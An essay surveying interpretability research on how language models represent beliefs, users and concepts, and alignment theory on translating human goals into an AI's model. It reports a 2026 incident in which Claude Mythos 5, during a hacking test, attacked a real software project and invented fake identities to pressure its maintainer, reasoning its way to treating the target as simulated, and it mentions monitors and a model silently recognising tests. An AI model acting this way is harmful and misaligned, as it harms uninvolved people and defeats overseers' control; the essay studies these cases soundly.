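In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked Llama-3-70B and two other models what one character believes a container holds. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. Carla believes her cup contains coffee, but if asked what she believes the bottle contains, the model should answer "unknown".

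In their account, the model marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. At the word for each drink, it also stores the markers for that drink's character and container. When asked about Carla and the cup, the model retrieves the marker "second drink" and, a few layers later, uses it to fetch the word "coffee".

The researchers tested this by copying activity from a second story into the original. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. When they copied the activity at the end of the question from any layer between 34 and 52, the model's answer about the original story changed from coffee to beer. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so the copied activity must have carried the marker "first drink" rather than the word "tea". When they copied activity from after layer 56, the answer changed to tea in all 80 cases.

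If the story says Carla can see what Bob does, the model creates another marker, which adds Bob's actions to the information it uses to answer questions about Carla.

This is good evidence that the model uses what the researchers found, because a surprising prediction about its answers came true. However, the markers record only who did what and who could see it. The characters never act on their beliefs, so the experiment tests very little of folk psychology. A stronger test would change the stored belief and check whether the model then predicts that Carla will reach for a different cup. The model had also already answered all 80 cases correctly before the experiment.

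### Who the user is

Several teams have looked for a model's internal representation of the person it is talking to. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that probes could identify demographic traits with 100 per cent accuracy when users introduced themselves, either by stating the trait or by giving other cues. Holmov and colleagues later built similar probes, which transferred badly to natural conversations. They scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on artificial introductions but at most 0.43 on natural conversations.

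The later study, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used a method that both reads a model's picture of its user and changes it. The researchers first asked a model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user in a real conversation, such as income, education and emotional state. They then trained two small maps, A and B. Map A compresses the model's activity at one layer, h, into a list v of 128 numbers. Map B adds those numbers to the activity h′ of a second copy of the model, which has not seen the conversation:

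v = A · h

new h′ = h′ + B · v

They adjusted both maps until the second copy gave the same answers about the user as the first. The second copy received only v from the conversation, so v had to contain what the first copy had inferred about the user.

To change the model's picture of a user, the researchers subtracted the average v for users the model classed as male from the average for those it classed as female, and added the difference to the activity. They did the same for 85 other pairs of values. In Llama-3.1-8B, these edits flipped 78 per cent of the model's answers about the chosen attribute. Edits calculated from the raw activity flipped 21 per cent, and random changes of the same size flipped 13 per cent. The advantage was smaller in the other two models. In one of them, Qwen3-8B, even random changes flipped 27 per cent.

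An answer about the user's gender shows only what the model outputs when asked, but the edits also changed the main character of a story and which film the model recommended. Changing the model's estimate of the user's intentions affected how often it refused the same request. The model therefore uses some of these categories when it generates responses.

The model's categories don't exactly match the human ones, though. Editing one attribute also flipped an average of 37 per cent of the answers about the others. Four of the attributes also lie along almost the same direction in v: good or bad intentions, trust in AI, tolerance of its errors, and a friendly or hostile style. People can easily imagine a friendly user with bad intentions or a trusting one who is rude, but a model that sorts users along this single direction might often get them wrong.

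The choice of 13 attributes also limits what the study could find. Holmov and colleagues note that a model's full picture of its user may contain things they never asked about. Their method would miss any distinction that has no human name.

### Emotions and roles

There is less causal evidence about emotions. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features to study one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The researchers combined the features most closely tied to each emotion into a single direction, then added that direction to the model's activity to push its writing towards the emotion. This tests whether the model uses the features when it writes, but not whether it uses them to predict people, for instance by expecting an angry clerk to leave the door shut.

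*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) studies the role, or persona, that a language model plays when it simulates the human side of a conversation. The researchers gave each simulated user a profile of how they write and interact, and added a "role vector" to the model's activity at several strengths. Another AI then ranked four versions of each conversation by how strongly they expressed each trait in the profile, with 1 as the strongest and 4 as the weakest. The vector clearly changed the model's behaviour, but adding more of it generally also weakened the traits in the profile, so it didn't adjust the role alone. For example, the average rank for how much the simulated user referred back to earlier context went from 2.24 without the vector to 2.83 at the highest strength.

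### Do different networks arrive at the same categories?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is closely related to the natural abstraction hypothesis. They argued that networks' representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even when one network learns from images and another from text.

Holmov and colleagues tested whether language models represent people in similar ways by comparing how their three models arranged the same users. On a standard measure of similarity that runs from 0 to 1, each pair of models scored between 0.73 and 0.79, compared with 0.01 when the users were shuffled. The researchers could also transfer a representation of a user from one model to another by rotating it. When the two models had disagreed, the receiving model matched the other 53 to 54 per cent of the time after the transfer,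 compared with 30 per cent after a random rotation.

The models agree with one another, but these results don't show why. All three learned from large amounts of human writing, and the researchers asked all three about the same 13 attributes. The models may have converged because these categories are useful for modelling people in general, or because the people who wrote the training text favoured them. Separating the two explanations would require testing whether the same categories appear in a network that learned about people without training on human writing.

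Vision models provide a partial test, since many learn mainly from pictures. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* by Google DeepMind and its collaborators. The researchers showed people and models three images at a time and asked which was the odd one out. When the images were a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and models all chose the cake. But given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people chose the starfish, while most of the models chose the cat, because they gave more weight to background colour and texture. This happened in many kinds of vision model, including classifiers that had learned from human labels. One model's internal map mixed up animals, food and furniture.

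The researchers then trained a small addition to one model on people's odd-one-out choices, used that model to generate millions of similar choices, and trained other models on those. The retrained models grouped images by categories such as animals and food. They also became better at learning a new category from a single picture and at handling unfamiliar kinds of image.

So human categories seem to be useful even to a machine, as Wentworth would expect, but ordinary training had not led the models to organise images around them. This is limited evidence against the claim that efficient prediction is enough to produce such categories, because the models were probably far less capable than the systems the hypothesis is mainly about, and they may have contained the human groupings in a form that these comparisons didn't detect.

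### Accurate predictions without the expected model

Newton's theory of gravity explains the paths of planets in terms of force, mass and distance. We might expect a network that predicts those paths very accurately to represent these quantities too. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by training a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

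The researchers then trained the same network a little further to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions were poor, although the task should have been easy if it had already learned Newton's theory. When the researchers searched for formulas that fitted the predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force was roughly proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is the mass of one of the bodies, so distance had no effect on gravity. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

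They found something similar with networks trained on lists of Othello moves. They trained these networks further to reconstruct the board. When a network got the board wrong, the wrong board often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. In further tests, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the legal moves were the same. Their original training had rewarded them only for predicting legal moves. These results are consistent with the high scores of the Othello probes, because a network can encode the whole board and still generalise from only part of what the board implies.

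Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit network had failed. One reason was that it received positions as 7,000 separate codes for each coordinate, so it had to learn which codes stood for neighbouring places, and it had learned this only roughly. They gave new networks ordinary coordinates, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. The networks still didn't arrive at Newton's theory unless they could see very little of the past:

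| Past positions the network can see | R² for reading forces | R² for reading the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

The network given 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. With only two positions, a network can't fit the ellipse reliably and computes the force instead. Since Liu and his colleagues relied on probes, they haven't shown directly that either network uses these quantities. A high probe score can also mislead, because a probe reads the force with an R² of about 0.9 even from the network that appears to work with ellipses.

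The predictor without Newton's concepts did better here. Similarly, a system with years of records about the clerk might predict her very well by assuming that her habits will continue, with little need to represent what she believes. It would probably go wrong when her colleague texts that the caller is a salesman, just as a fitted ellipse would go wrong if another star passed by. The analogy is imperfect, though, because two positions of a planet reveal its speed and direction, which is nearly everything that matters for its path, while two glimpses of the clerk reveal very little about what she believes.

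### Features that nobody can name

Researchers don't know what most of the activity in language models represents. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how features that looked clear at first turned out to be vague. A feature that seemed to stand for God might also respond to anything awe-inspiring, or to text with no obvious connection to God. Different teams also produced different maps of the same model. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic as saying that a large part of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

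Recent work on individual neurons is more encouraging. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that people can briefly describe what many neurons in language models do, and can use the descriptions to predict when those neurons will fire. Nick Cammarata, their colleague at the interpretability company Goodfire, counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimated, in a preliminary check of the model Qwen3-32B, that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main function. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but warns against comparing the 90 per cent directly with much lower earlier estimates, because they measured different things.

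If the estimate holds, language models contain fewer alien concepts than Yudkowsky or Christiano and colleagues feared. But short descriptions of individual parts, such as a neuron that responds to the word "Colorado", don't explain how thousands of parts combine to produce a decision.

Interpretability teams at two leading laboratories no longer treat a full explanation of a model's mechanisms as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced this change in Nanda, Engels and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's team followed a year later, and Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains that it now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A full explanation has proved difficult, but translating a model's activity into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on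 tools that do this. These tools are not yet reliable enough to be the primary defence against a misbehaving model, but they are increasingly needed because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these translators, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a piece of activity into a written description. The second reconstructs the activity from that description alone, and the researchers train both to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. The descriptions have included users' gender and occupation when the conversation implied them. They have also revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without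 mentioning this in its answer.

However, the training rewards descriptions only for helping with the reconstruction, not directly for being true or easy to understand. Since the descriptions are in English, they will tend to use human categories whether or not the model's activity is organised that way. A description such as "the user seems anxious" might be a faithful translation or merely the nearest English phrase. Researchers can check by changing the activity in the way the phrase suggests and watching what the model does. Because of this uncertainty, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested their findings with independent methods.

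### Would a system trained by reward look the same?

Almost all the evidence for human categories comes from models that, like Centaur, were first trained to predict human text, a task where it helps to track what people believe, want and promise. A system that learned mainly from rewards would need only the distinctions that affect which action brings the most reward, as in the toy example of the clerk and the tones. The Othello networks kept what they needed to find legal moves, which suggests that even training on a simple game can lead a network to keep the distinctions its task requires. Dezfouli's steering network learned to influence people in a similar way, from rewards and without any words.

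Training by reward might still lead a system to human categories if it had to deal with many people in many situations for a long time. Nobody has shown this with a system that started without human text, and the best current methods would be hard to apply to one because they rely on language. Holmov and his colleagues had to ask their models multiple-choice questions. A natural language autoencoder starts as a copy of the model it translates, so that model must already be able to write.

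Most of the strongest systems today fall between these cases, because their developers train them first on text and then with rewards. Reward training starts with a model that already has human categories, and it may be easier to keep using them than to replace them. But it could also change how the categories affect the model's choices. For example, a model might keep an accurate concept of harm but give it less weight after being rewarded for finishing tasks.

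### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

A model's actions can differ greatly from its answers, as one incident shows. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests give models access to the open internet and switch off some safety filters. Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that after its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attack did not succeed.

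AISI published its analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour in October. The researchers gave the model a summary of what it had done so far and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. When asked, it often said that attacking would cause harm. The attack rate didn't fall when they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

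The model could therefore answer in human categories such as "harm" and "real person", but its answers predicted its actions poorly. This may be because it made the judgment about harm only when asked. The researchers asked about harm in separate runs, so the judgment may not have affected the runs where the model attacked.

Mythos 5's written reasoning suggests another explanation. In many runs, the model considered whether the target was real and wrongly concluded that it was simulated. The Indian Express reports that the model never mistook a simulated target for a real one, whereas random confusion would probably have produced errors in both directions. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that the reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let the model continue its task. If so, the category of a real person appeared in its reasoning, but the task influenced how the model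 applied it. This evidence is only suggestive, because written reasoning isn't always a reliable record of what caused a decision.

The fake identities also suggest that Mythos 5 used what it had learned about people to get past the maintainer. Inventing several people to support a request makes sense only if the maintainer is likely to be swayed by what others seem to think.

When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. Those models presumably also had concepts of harm and of a real person, so a difference in categories is unlikely to explain the gap. A more likely explanation is a difference in what each model's training had led it to pursue.

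## Why is a human goal hard to state in a physical model?

To make a machine pursue a human goal, its designers have to state the goal in terms the machine's model contains. If the model describes people only as moving matter, the designers have to work out which arrangements of matter the goal refers to. The physical facts alone may not determine what a person wants.

### Finding values among molecules

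In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth considers a simulation of every molecule in some people. In one sense the simulation "knows" human values, because the simulated people have values in the same way that real people do, and it correctly predicts everything those values lead them to do. Wentworth extends this to any model that predicts the world well enough, since it also has to predict the people in it and so must contain their values in some form. But a designer who wants the machine to act on those values still lacks their embedding, the rule for which states of the model count as someone valuing something.

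The designer might not recognise the embedding even if it were short. To find "tree" in a neural network, a researcher can show it pictures of trees and see which neurons respond. Values are harder to look for because, as Wentworth points out, nobody knows what kind of thing they are. They might be a ranking of possible worlds, a collection of separate drives or something else.

*The Pointers Problem* attributes much of the difficulty to people mostly valuing latent variables in their own models. For example, someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, though they will never find out. This goal is about the friend's happiness, not anything the person will observe. Nor is it about quantum fields, since people had values long before anyone had heard of those. The machine's model may have no variable for the friend's happiness.

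Wentworth defines the pointers problem as finding which functions of which variables in the world, or in another mind's model, correspond to a person's latent variables. Sometimes none do, as when someone wants ghosts to be happy. A machine that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions because it will expect ghosts, while one with a better model will have nothing to apply the goal to. One reader of the essay suggested that the machine should learn how people would want to revise such a concept. For example, a family that has tried to please its ancestors' spirits might stop believing in spirits and decide that it still wants to honour the dead.

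The problem remains even if people are shown possible outcomes. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks worlds low if news photographs show mass graves, but doesn't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that the person only objects to genocides that reach the news.

### What would a rule against deceiving the clerk need?

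Suppose the designers of the AI outside the nine-cell clerk's door add the instruction "do not deceive her".

The AI's model contains nine cells, three sounds and a door. It has no variable for who is outside, so it can't distinguish a true belief from a false one. The designers therefore have to add a variable m, which is 1 if the manager is really there and 0 otherwise. They also have to supply B, the embedding of her belief that the caller is the manager, which is 1 if at least five cells are on and 0 otherwise. A sound then deceives the clerk if:

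B = 0 before the sound, B = 1 after it, and m = 0

A tone that convinces the listener that the manager is there deceives her only if the manager is away. Either way, the tone switches on the same cells in her brain and gets the same door opened, so nobody could tell by inspecting her brain whether she had been deceived.

The designers might try to avoid using B by forbidding any sound that opens the door while the manager is away. In the toy example, this rule gives the same results because the door opens exactly when she holds the belief. But if the lock jams, the AI can make her believe something false without breaking the rule. For a real clerk, the designers would need embeddings for what she believes, what the belief is about and how the AI caused it. They would also have to account for true statements that mislead and false ones that are obviously jokes.

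### Carrying a goal into a new model

An AI can face a similar problem with its own goal when it improves its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of a machine that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can no longer tell which states satisfy its goal. The programmers could define the goal by the machine's sensor readings, which both models share. De Blanc rejects this because the programmers care about the region itself, and the machine might manipulate the readings.

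He proposes translating the machine's utility function, U, which gives every state in the old model a score. For each state s in the new model, a map φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state t in the old one. The score of s is then an average of the old scores:

U_new(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U_old(t)

To find φ, de Blanc makes each model simulate the other. A program converts a state of the new model into the old one, predicts there what an action will do, and converts the result back with a second map. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and both models should predict the same sensor readings. The program adjusts the two maps to make the total mismatch as small as possible. (It measures mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.)

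De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations. The best map that the program found in ten runs was:

| Location in the new model | Corresponding location in the old model |
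|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The translated goal gives a score of 1 to the new right end and 0 to everywhere else, as most people would expect.

The same map handles some other goals less well. If the agent had wanted to be in the left half of the old corridor, at location 1 or 2, the middle of the new corridor would score 0.503, but nobody decided whether the middle counts as the left half. De Blanc notes that converting a state to the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true of the new corridor's two ends, but the middle comes back as the middle only 28 per cent of the time, and otherwise almost always as one of its neighbours. His method keeps the distinctions that help the models predict each other, which may not be the ones that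 matter for the goal.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that large ontologies would require too much computation. The map needs an entry for every pair of old and new states, which is 20 for the corridor. Two models with 50 on/off variables each would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. The program starts from a random map and makes small improvements, and even in the corridor it reached several different solutions that it couldn't improve further. The method also assumes that both models have the same sensors and actions, but an AI's usually differ from a person's.

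Vanessa Kosoy, who studies mathematical theories of agents, has suggested defining the goal in terms of a deliberately vague model from the start. The AI would then consider only more detailed models that come with a map back to the vague one. This avoids the crisis, but the designers have to guess what every later model will have in common.

### Why the length of a translation matters

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth simplifies his argument by supposing that an AI with alien concepts can't represent human ones at all. He says the more realistic danger is that a faithful translation exists but is so long that people would need very high precision to give it to the AI.

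Suppose the designers don't know which microstates of the nine-cell clerk correspond to her belief, but can check any microstate to find out whether she holds the belief in it. If they know that the rule has the form "at least k cells on", with k between 1 and 9, they can find k with four checks. If the belief could correspond to any list of microstates, they have to check all 512. With 20 cells, they need five checks for the short rule and more than a million for the list.

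A long translation is also more likely to contain mistakes, and an AI that searches for the best action may find one that exploits them. Suppose the list is right about 511 microstates but wrongly classes the one with all nine cells on as "does not believe". Someone who checks 100 random microstates has an 82 per cent chance of missing the mistake. If the AI can play a sound that switches on all nine cells, this one mistake makes the rule useless. From any of the 256 microstates in which she doesn't yet hold the belief, the sound will convince her and open the door without breaking the rule.

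If a trained network already has a simple embedding of human values, ordinary feedback might be enough to make the system use it. Feedback is only a rough guide to what people want, so a system trained on it might learn to predict the feedback, including its mistakes. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth suggests that the system might instead use the model of human values it already has. This requires feedback that is good enough to make that model useful, but too noisy for the system to learn exactly how people produce it. Wentworth gives this a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working if a simple embedding exists, and warns that there might be no feedback that meets both conditions.

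### Do the physical facts settle what a person wants?

The toy clerk has a definite belief, and the designers only have to find it. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis asked the deeper question of how someone who knows all the physical facts about a man named Karl could work out from them what Karl believes, what he wants and what his sentences mean. An AI with a perfect molecular simulation of Karl would be in the same position.

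Lewis thought that the interpreter needs general principles about persons as well as the physical facts. For example, the interpreter should attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs and desires that the interpreter would have had with Karl's history, and those beliefs and desires should make Karl's behaviour reasonable. Lewis was confident that the right principles would leave essentially one solution. If someone proved that two very different solutions satisfied every principle found so far, Lewis would conclude that some principles were still missing.

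W. V. Quine had reached a different conclusion in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in a rabbit's life", since all three are present together. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but would first have to translate "same", and could keep any of the three theories by translating that word differently. Quine concluded that conflicting translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would show which was right.

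A machine can predict when people will say "gavagai" without choosing between these translations, but it has to choose one to follow an instruction to preserve gavagais, because preserving a rabbit is different from preserving one moment of its life.

### One pattern of behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a related result about goals. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The result is a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

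p(R) = π

"Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" proves that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is almost trivial, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. More observation won't identify the person's reward function, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

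Suppose the clerk always opens the door to an applicant with an appointment and never to a salesman. If keeping the door shut always scores 0, at least four readings fit:

| Reading | Score for opening to the applicant | Score for opening to the salesman | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | +1 | −1 | Takes the better option |
| Reversed | −1 | +1 | Takes the worse option |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | Ignores the scores |
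| Timid | +1 | +0.5 | Takes the better option, but wrongly deducts 0.8 for unexpected callers |

All four predict her behaviour perfectly, but they imply different actions for an AI that controls the door on her behalf. The AI should keep the salesman out under the sensible reading, let in only the salesman under the reversed reading, and let in both callers under the timid one.

If the AI can't decide between the sensible and reversed readings, its safest plan is to keep everyone out. This scores 0 on both readings, while the best plan for either one scores 1 and the worst scores −1. The safest plan therefore falls 1 point short of the best, which is half the worst plan's loss of 2. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that if every reward function is possible, no plan can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss.

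When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reading. Every reading has to contain enough information to produce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The habit reading is among the simplest because it adds only an instruction to ignore the scores to that program. Any sensible reading also has a reversed counterpart of about the same length, since a program needs only a few extra symbols to change the sign of both the reward function and the planner.

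They also argue, without proving it, that the reading most people would call sensible is more complex than these, because it has to specify every human bias precisely. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and someone's view of their own values can depend on the order of the questions they're asked. The results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible reading takes a single symbol.

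Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour doesn't settle what they want. Suppose a woman sends a parcel to a stranger and later gets a message saying either "arrived" or "lost". Either message is right nine times out of ten. She might value the parcel's arrival at 10, or she might value the message "arrived" at 9 and the message "lost" at 1. Both readings predict the same choices as long as her trust in the messages doesn't change, but if the second is correct, an AI could satisfy her by faking the "arrived" message. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx points out that people care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample.

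### Are people like thermostats?

The commenter who compared people to thermostats made a similar point. Suppose someone holds a candle under a thermostat's sensor, so the heating stays off while the room gets cold. We could say the thermostat has what it wants, a warm sensor, or that it wants a warm room and the candle has fooled it. If the thermostat breaks, we could say it has changed its mind or that it would want someone to repair it. In the commenter's view, an AI would need extra assumptions to choose between such readings of a person, however well it predicted the person's behavior.

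One objection to comparing people with thermostats is that people really do have goals, which imply what would satisfy them even in situations that haven't arisen, while thermostats don't. If there were no fact about what people want, there would also be no fact about whether an AI was serving them. One reply is that it is easy to say what a goal requires but hard to say which goal a person has. For example, someone who wants to survive may still drive a car. This could mean that they misjudge the risk, or that they value other things enough to accept it.

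Both sides are partly right. On any plausible interpretation, the driver doesn't want to crash, but there may be no exact fact about how much risk they would accept to save ten minutes.

### Evidence from brains and evolution

The objector also pointed out that Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers only what an observer can infer from behaviour. Evidence about people's brains and evolutionary history might help.

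An example from Armstrong and Mindermann's own paper supports the idea of looking inside the brain. Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could read the algorithm in her brain could tell which goal she had, because one version uses the cards and the other uses Bob's behaviour. But they would have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, so they would already need the embeddings.

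Brain recordings alone don't rule out the reversed reading either. Suppose certain cells in the clerk's brain always fire fastest for the option she is about to choose. Most scientists would say the firing rate reflects how much she values each option. But someone could say it reflects how much she dislikes each option, and that she always picks the one she dislikes most. Nearly everyone would reject this because they sensibly assume that people generally pursue what they want, but that assumption doesn't come from the recordings.

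The writer who made the thermostat comparison gives a similar reply about evolution. Evolution can help show what people want only if we already know what evolved creatures tend to want, and we can know that only if we have already interpreted some of them. Armstrong and Mindermann add that human goals certainly aren't the same as evolution's, since people use contraception, for example.

### Building in assumptions

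Armstrong and Mindermann see some hope of solving the problem. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. They must therefore share some assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope to find a small set that designers could build into an AI.

One common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often than worse ones. If V(a) is the value of option a, the probability of choosing it is:

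P(a) = e^V(a) / Σ_b e^V(b)

For instance, if a clerk opens the door to applicants 88 per cent of the time, the assumption implies that opening it is worth 2 more to her than keeping it shut. It excludes the reversed reading, but it gives the wrong result for the timid clerk because it counts her repeated mistake as a preference. Researchers have added specific biases to such models, such as short-sighted planning, but each of these is a further assumption.

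The assumptions matter even more if the AI can change what people want. When someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, we could conclude that they really want it or that the advertisement has overridden their preferences. Suppose an AI can leave a person as they are, with a result worth 10 to them. It could also give them new desires that it can satisfy to a value of 1,000, though the result would be worth only 5 by their original desires. If the AI thinks there is just a 1 per cent chance that the new desires count as the person's own, the expected value of changing them is:

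0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5 = 14.95

This is more than 10, so the AI will change the person.

### Do complex minds have fewer possible readings?

Dennett argues that the problem shrinks as a system gets more complex. A simple thermostat could also control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its internal states have little to do with heat in particular. He imagines giving it an eye that recognises shivering people, the knowledge that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs it could do without internal changes. Eventually only one reading of its internal states remains in practice, though others are always possible in principle. Dennett thinks the possibility of radically different but equally good readings of a human is practically negligible.

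This is a good reply to doubts about what someone's beliefs refer to. It is weaker against Armstrong and Mindermann. Their proof covers policies of any complexity, so Dennett's improved thermostat has a reversed reading just as the simple one does. Dennett avoids this reading by also relying on normative assumptions. He tells interpreters to start from the desires a system ought to have, such as survival and comfort, and to assume that it acts rationally. His later example of Ella also allows two reliable accounts of one person to disagree about something as serious as suicide.

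Small differences between interpretations of a human goal may matter more when a powerful AI acts on them than when a neighbour or friend does. People mostly deal with one another in familiar situations, where plausible interpretations lead to much the same actions. A powerful AI could create new situations where those interpretations lead to different actions.

### Looking for agents with mathematics

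Some researchers are trying to define agents and their goals precisely enough that a program could in principle find them in a physical model. ELSI's *Bayesian Agents in a Physical World* describes one such project. Its "interpretation map" is a function that takes the state of a physical system and returns an agent's beliefs and goals. The researchers accept that some systems may have several consistent interpretations and others none.

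Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed a more ambitious theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for cases where the true environment may not be among the learner's hypotheses. Any agent that is part of the world it studies is in this position, because it can't contain a full description of something larger than itself.

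In the physicalist version, each hypothesis covers both the physical state of the world and the outputs of computer programs. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the world is running. Roughly, the world is running a program if the world's physical state would have been different had the program's output been different. The clerk's brain would count as running a program for answering the door if the door would have moved differently had the program's output been different.

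Once the theory has identified a program, it still has to find the program's goal. Under Kosoy's proposal, known as PreDCA, a candidate goal is more likely if it is simple and if few randomly chosen policies would achieve it as well as the agent does. We can apply the second part to the clerk, who has four possible policies because she can open or not open to each of two callers:

| Reading | Policies that do at least as well as hers |
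|---|---|
| Sensible | 1 of 4 |
| Timid | 2 of 4 |
| Habit | 4 of 4 |
| Reversed | 4 of 4 |

The sensible reading does best, and the habit and reversed readings get no support. This method is a clear improvement on simplicity alone. But it works by assuming that agents are good at getting what they want, so it favours the sensible reading over the timid one even when the clerk is timid.

According to Kosoy, the strongest objection to the theory is that it doesn't seem to fit human preferences. The theory requires that running more programs never makes things worse for an agent. If so, the destruction of the universe would be the worst possible outcome for every agent, and death would be the worst for a selfish one. But people can easily imagine fates worse than death. Kosoy knows of several ways to deal with this, but says each means accepting a strange philosophical conclusion. About a year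 after publishing the theory, she had made little progress on its open problems but had found no new ones.

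## Could the system simulate a person's answer instead of translating the goal?

An AI that can simulate people might not need their goals translated into its own terms. Gooen raised this objection in his exchange with Wentworth. Suppose a company's directors tell the AI to improve the company in a way that they would accept after long deliberation. Even if the AI has no concept of a company, it can predict how a person would answer "Is this still the company?" Gooen suggested telling the AI that the words in the instruction have their ordinary human meanings and letting it work out what those are.

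Another participant pointed out that an AI modelling people as quantum fields could simulate someone's favourite philosopher and ask the simulation about a moral dilemma. If the simulation is accurate enough, its answer should be as good as the philosopher's own.

Wentworth can't object that the AI is unable to do this, because his thought experiment assumes it can predict what anyone will say. The disagreement is about whether the AI would use that ability to pursue what people meant.

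### What has the AI learned to predict?

Wentworth answered that the AI would still pursue its own version of the goal. Adding "in the ordinary human sense" doesn't avoid this, because the AI has to interpret that phrase too.

A commenter who took Wentworth's side explained how that version could differ from what the directors meant. While a person is judging the AI's actions, the person's real answers keep its predictions accurate. When nobody is there, the AI has to predict what a person would have said, and the result depends on what it learned to predict during training.

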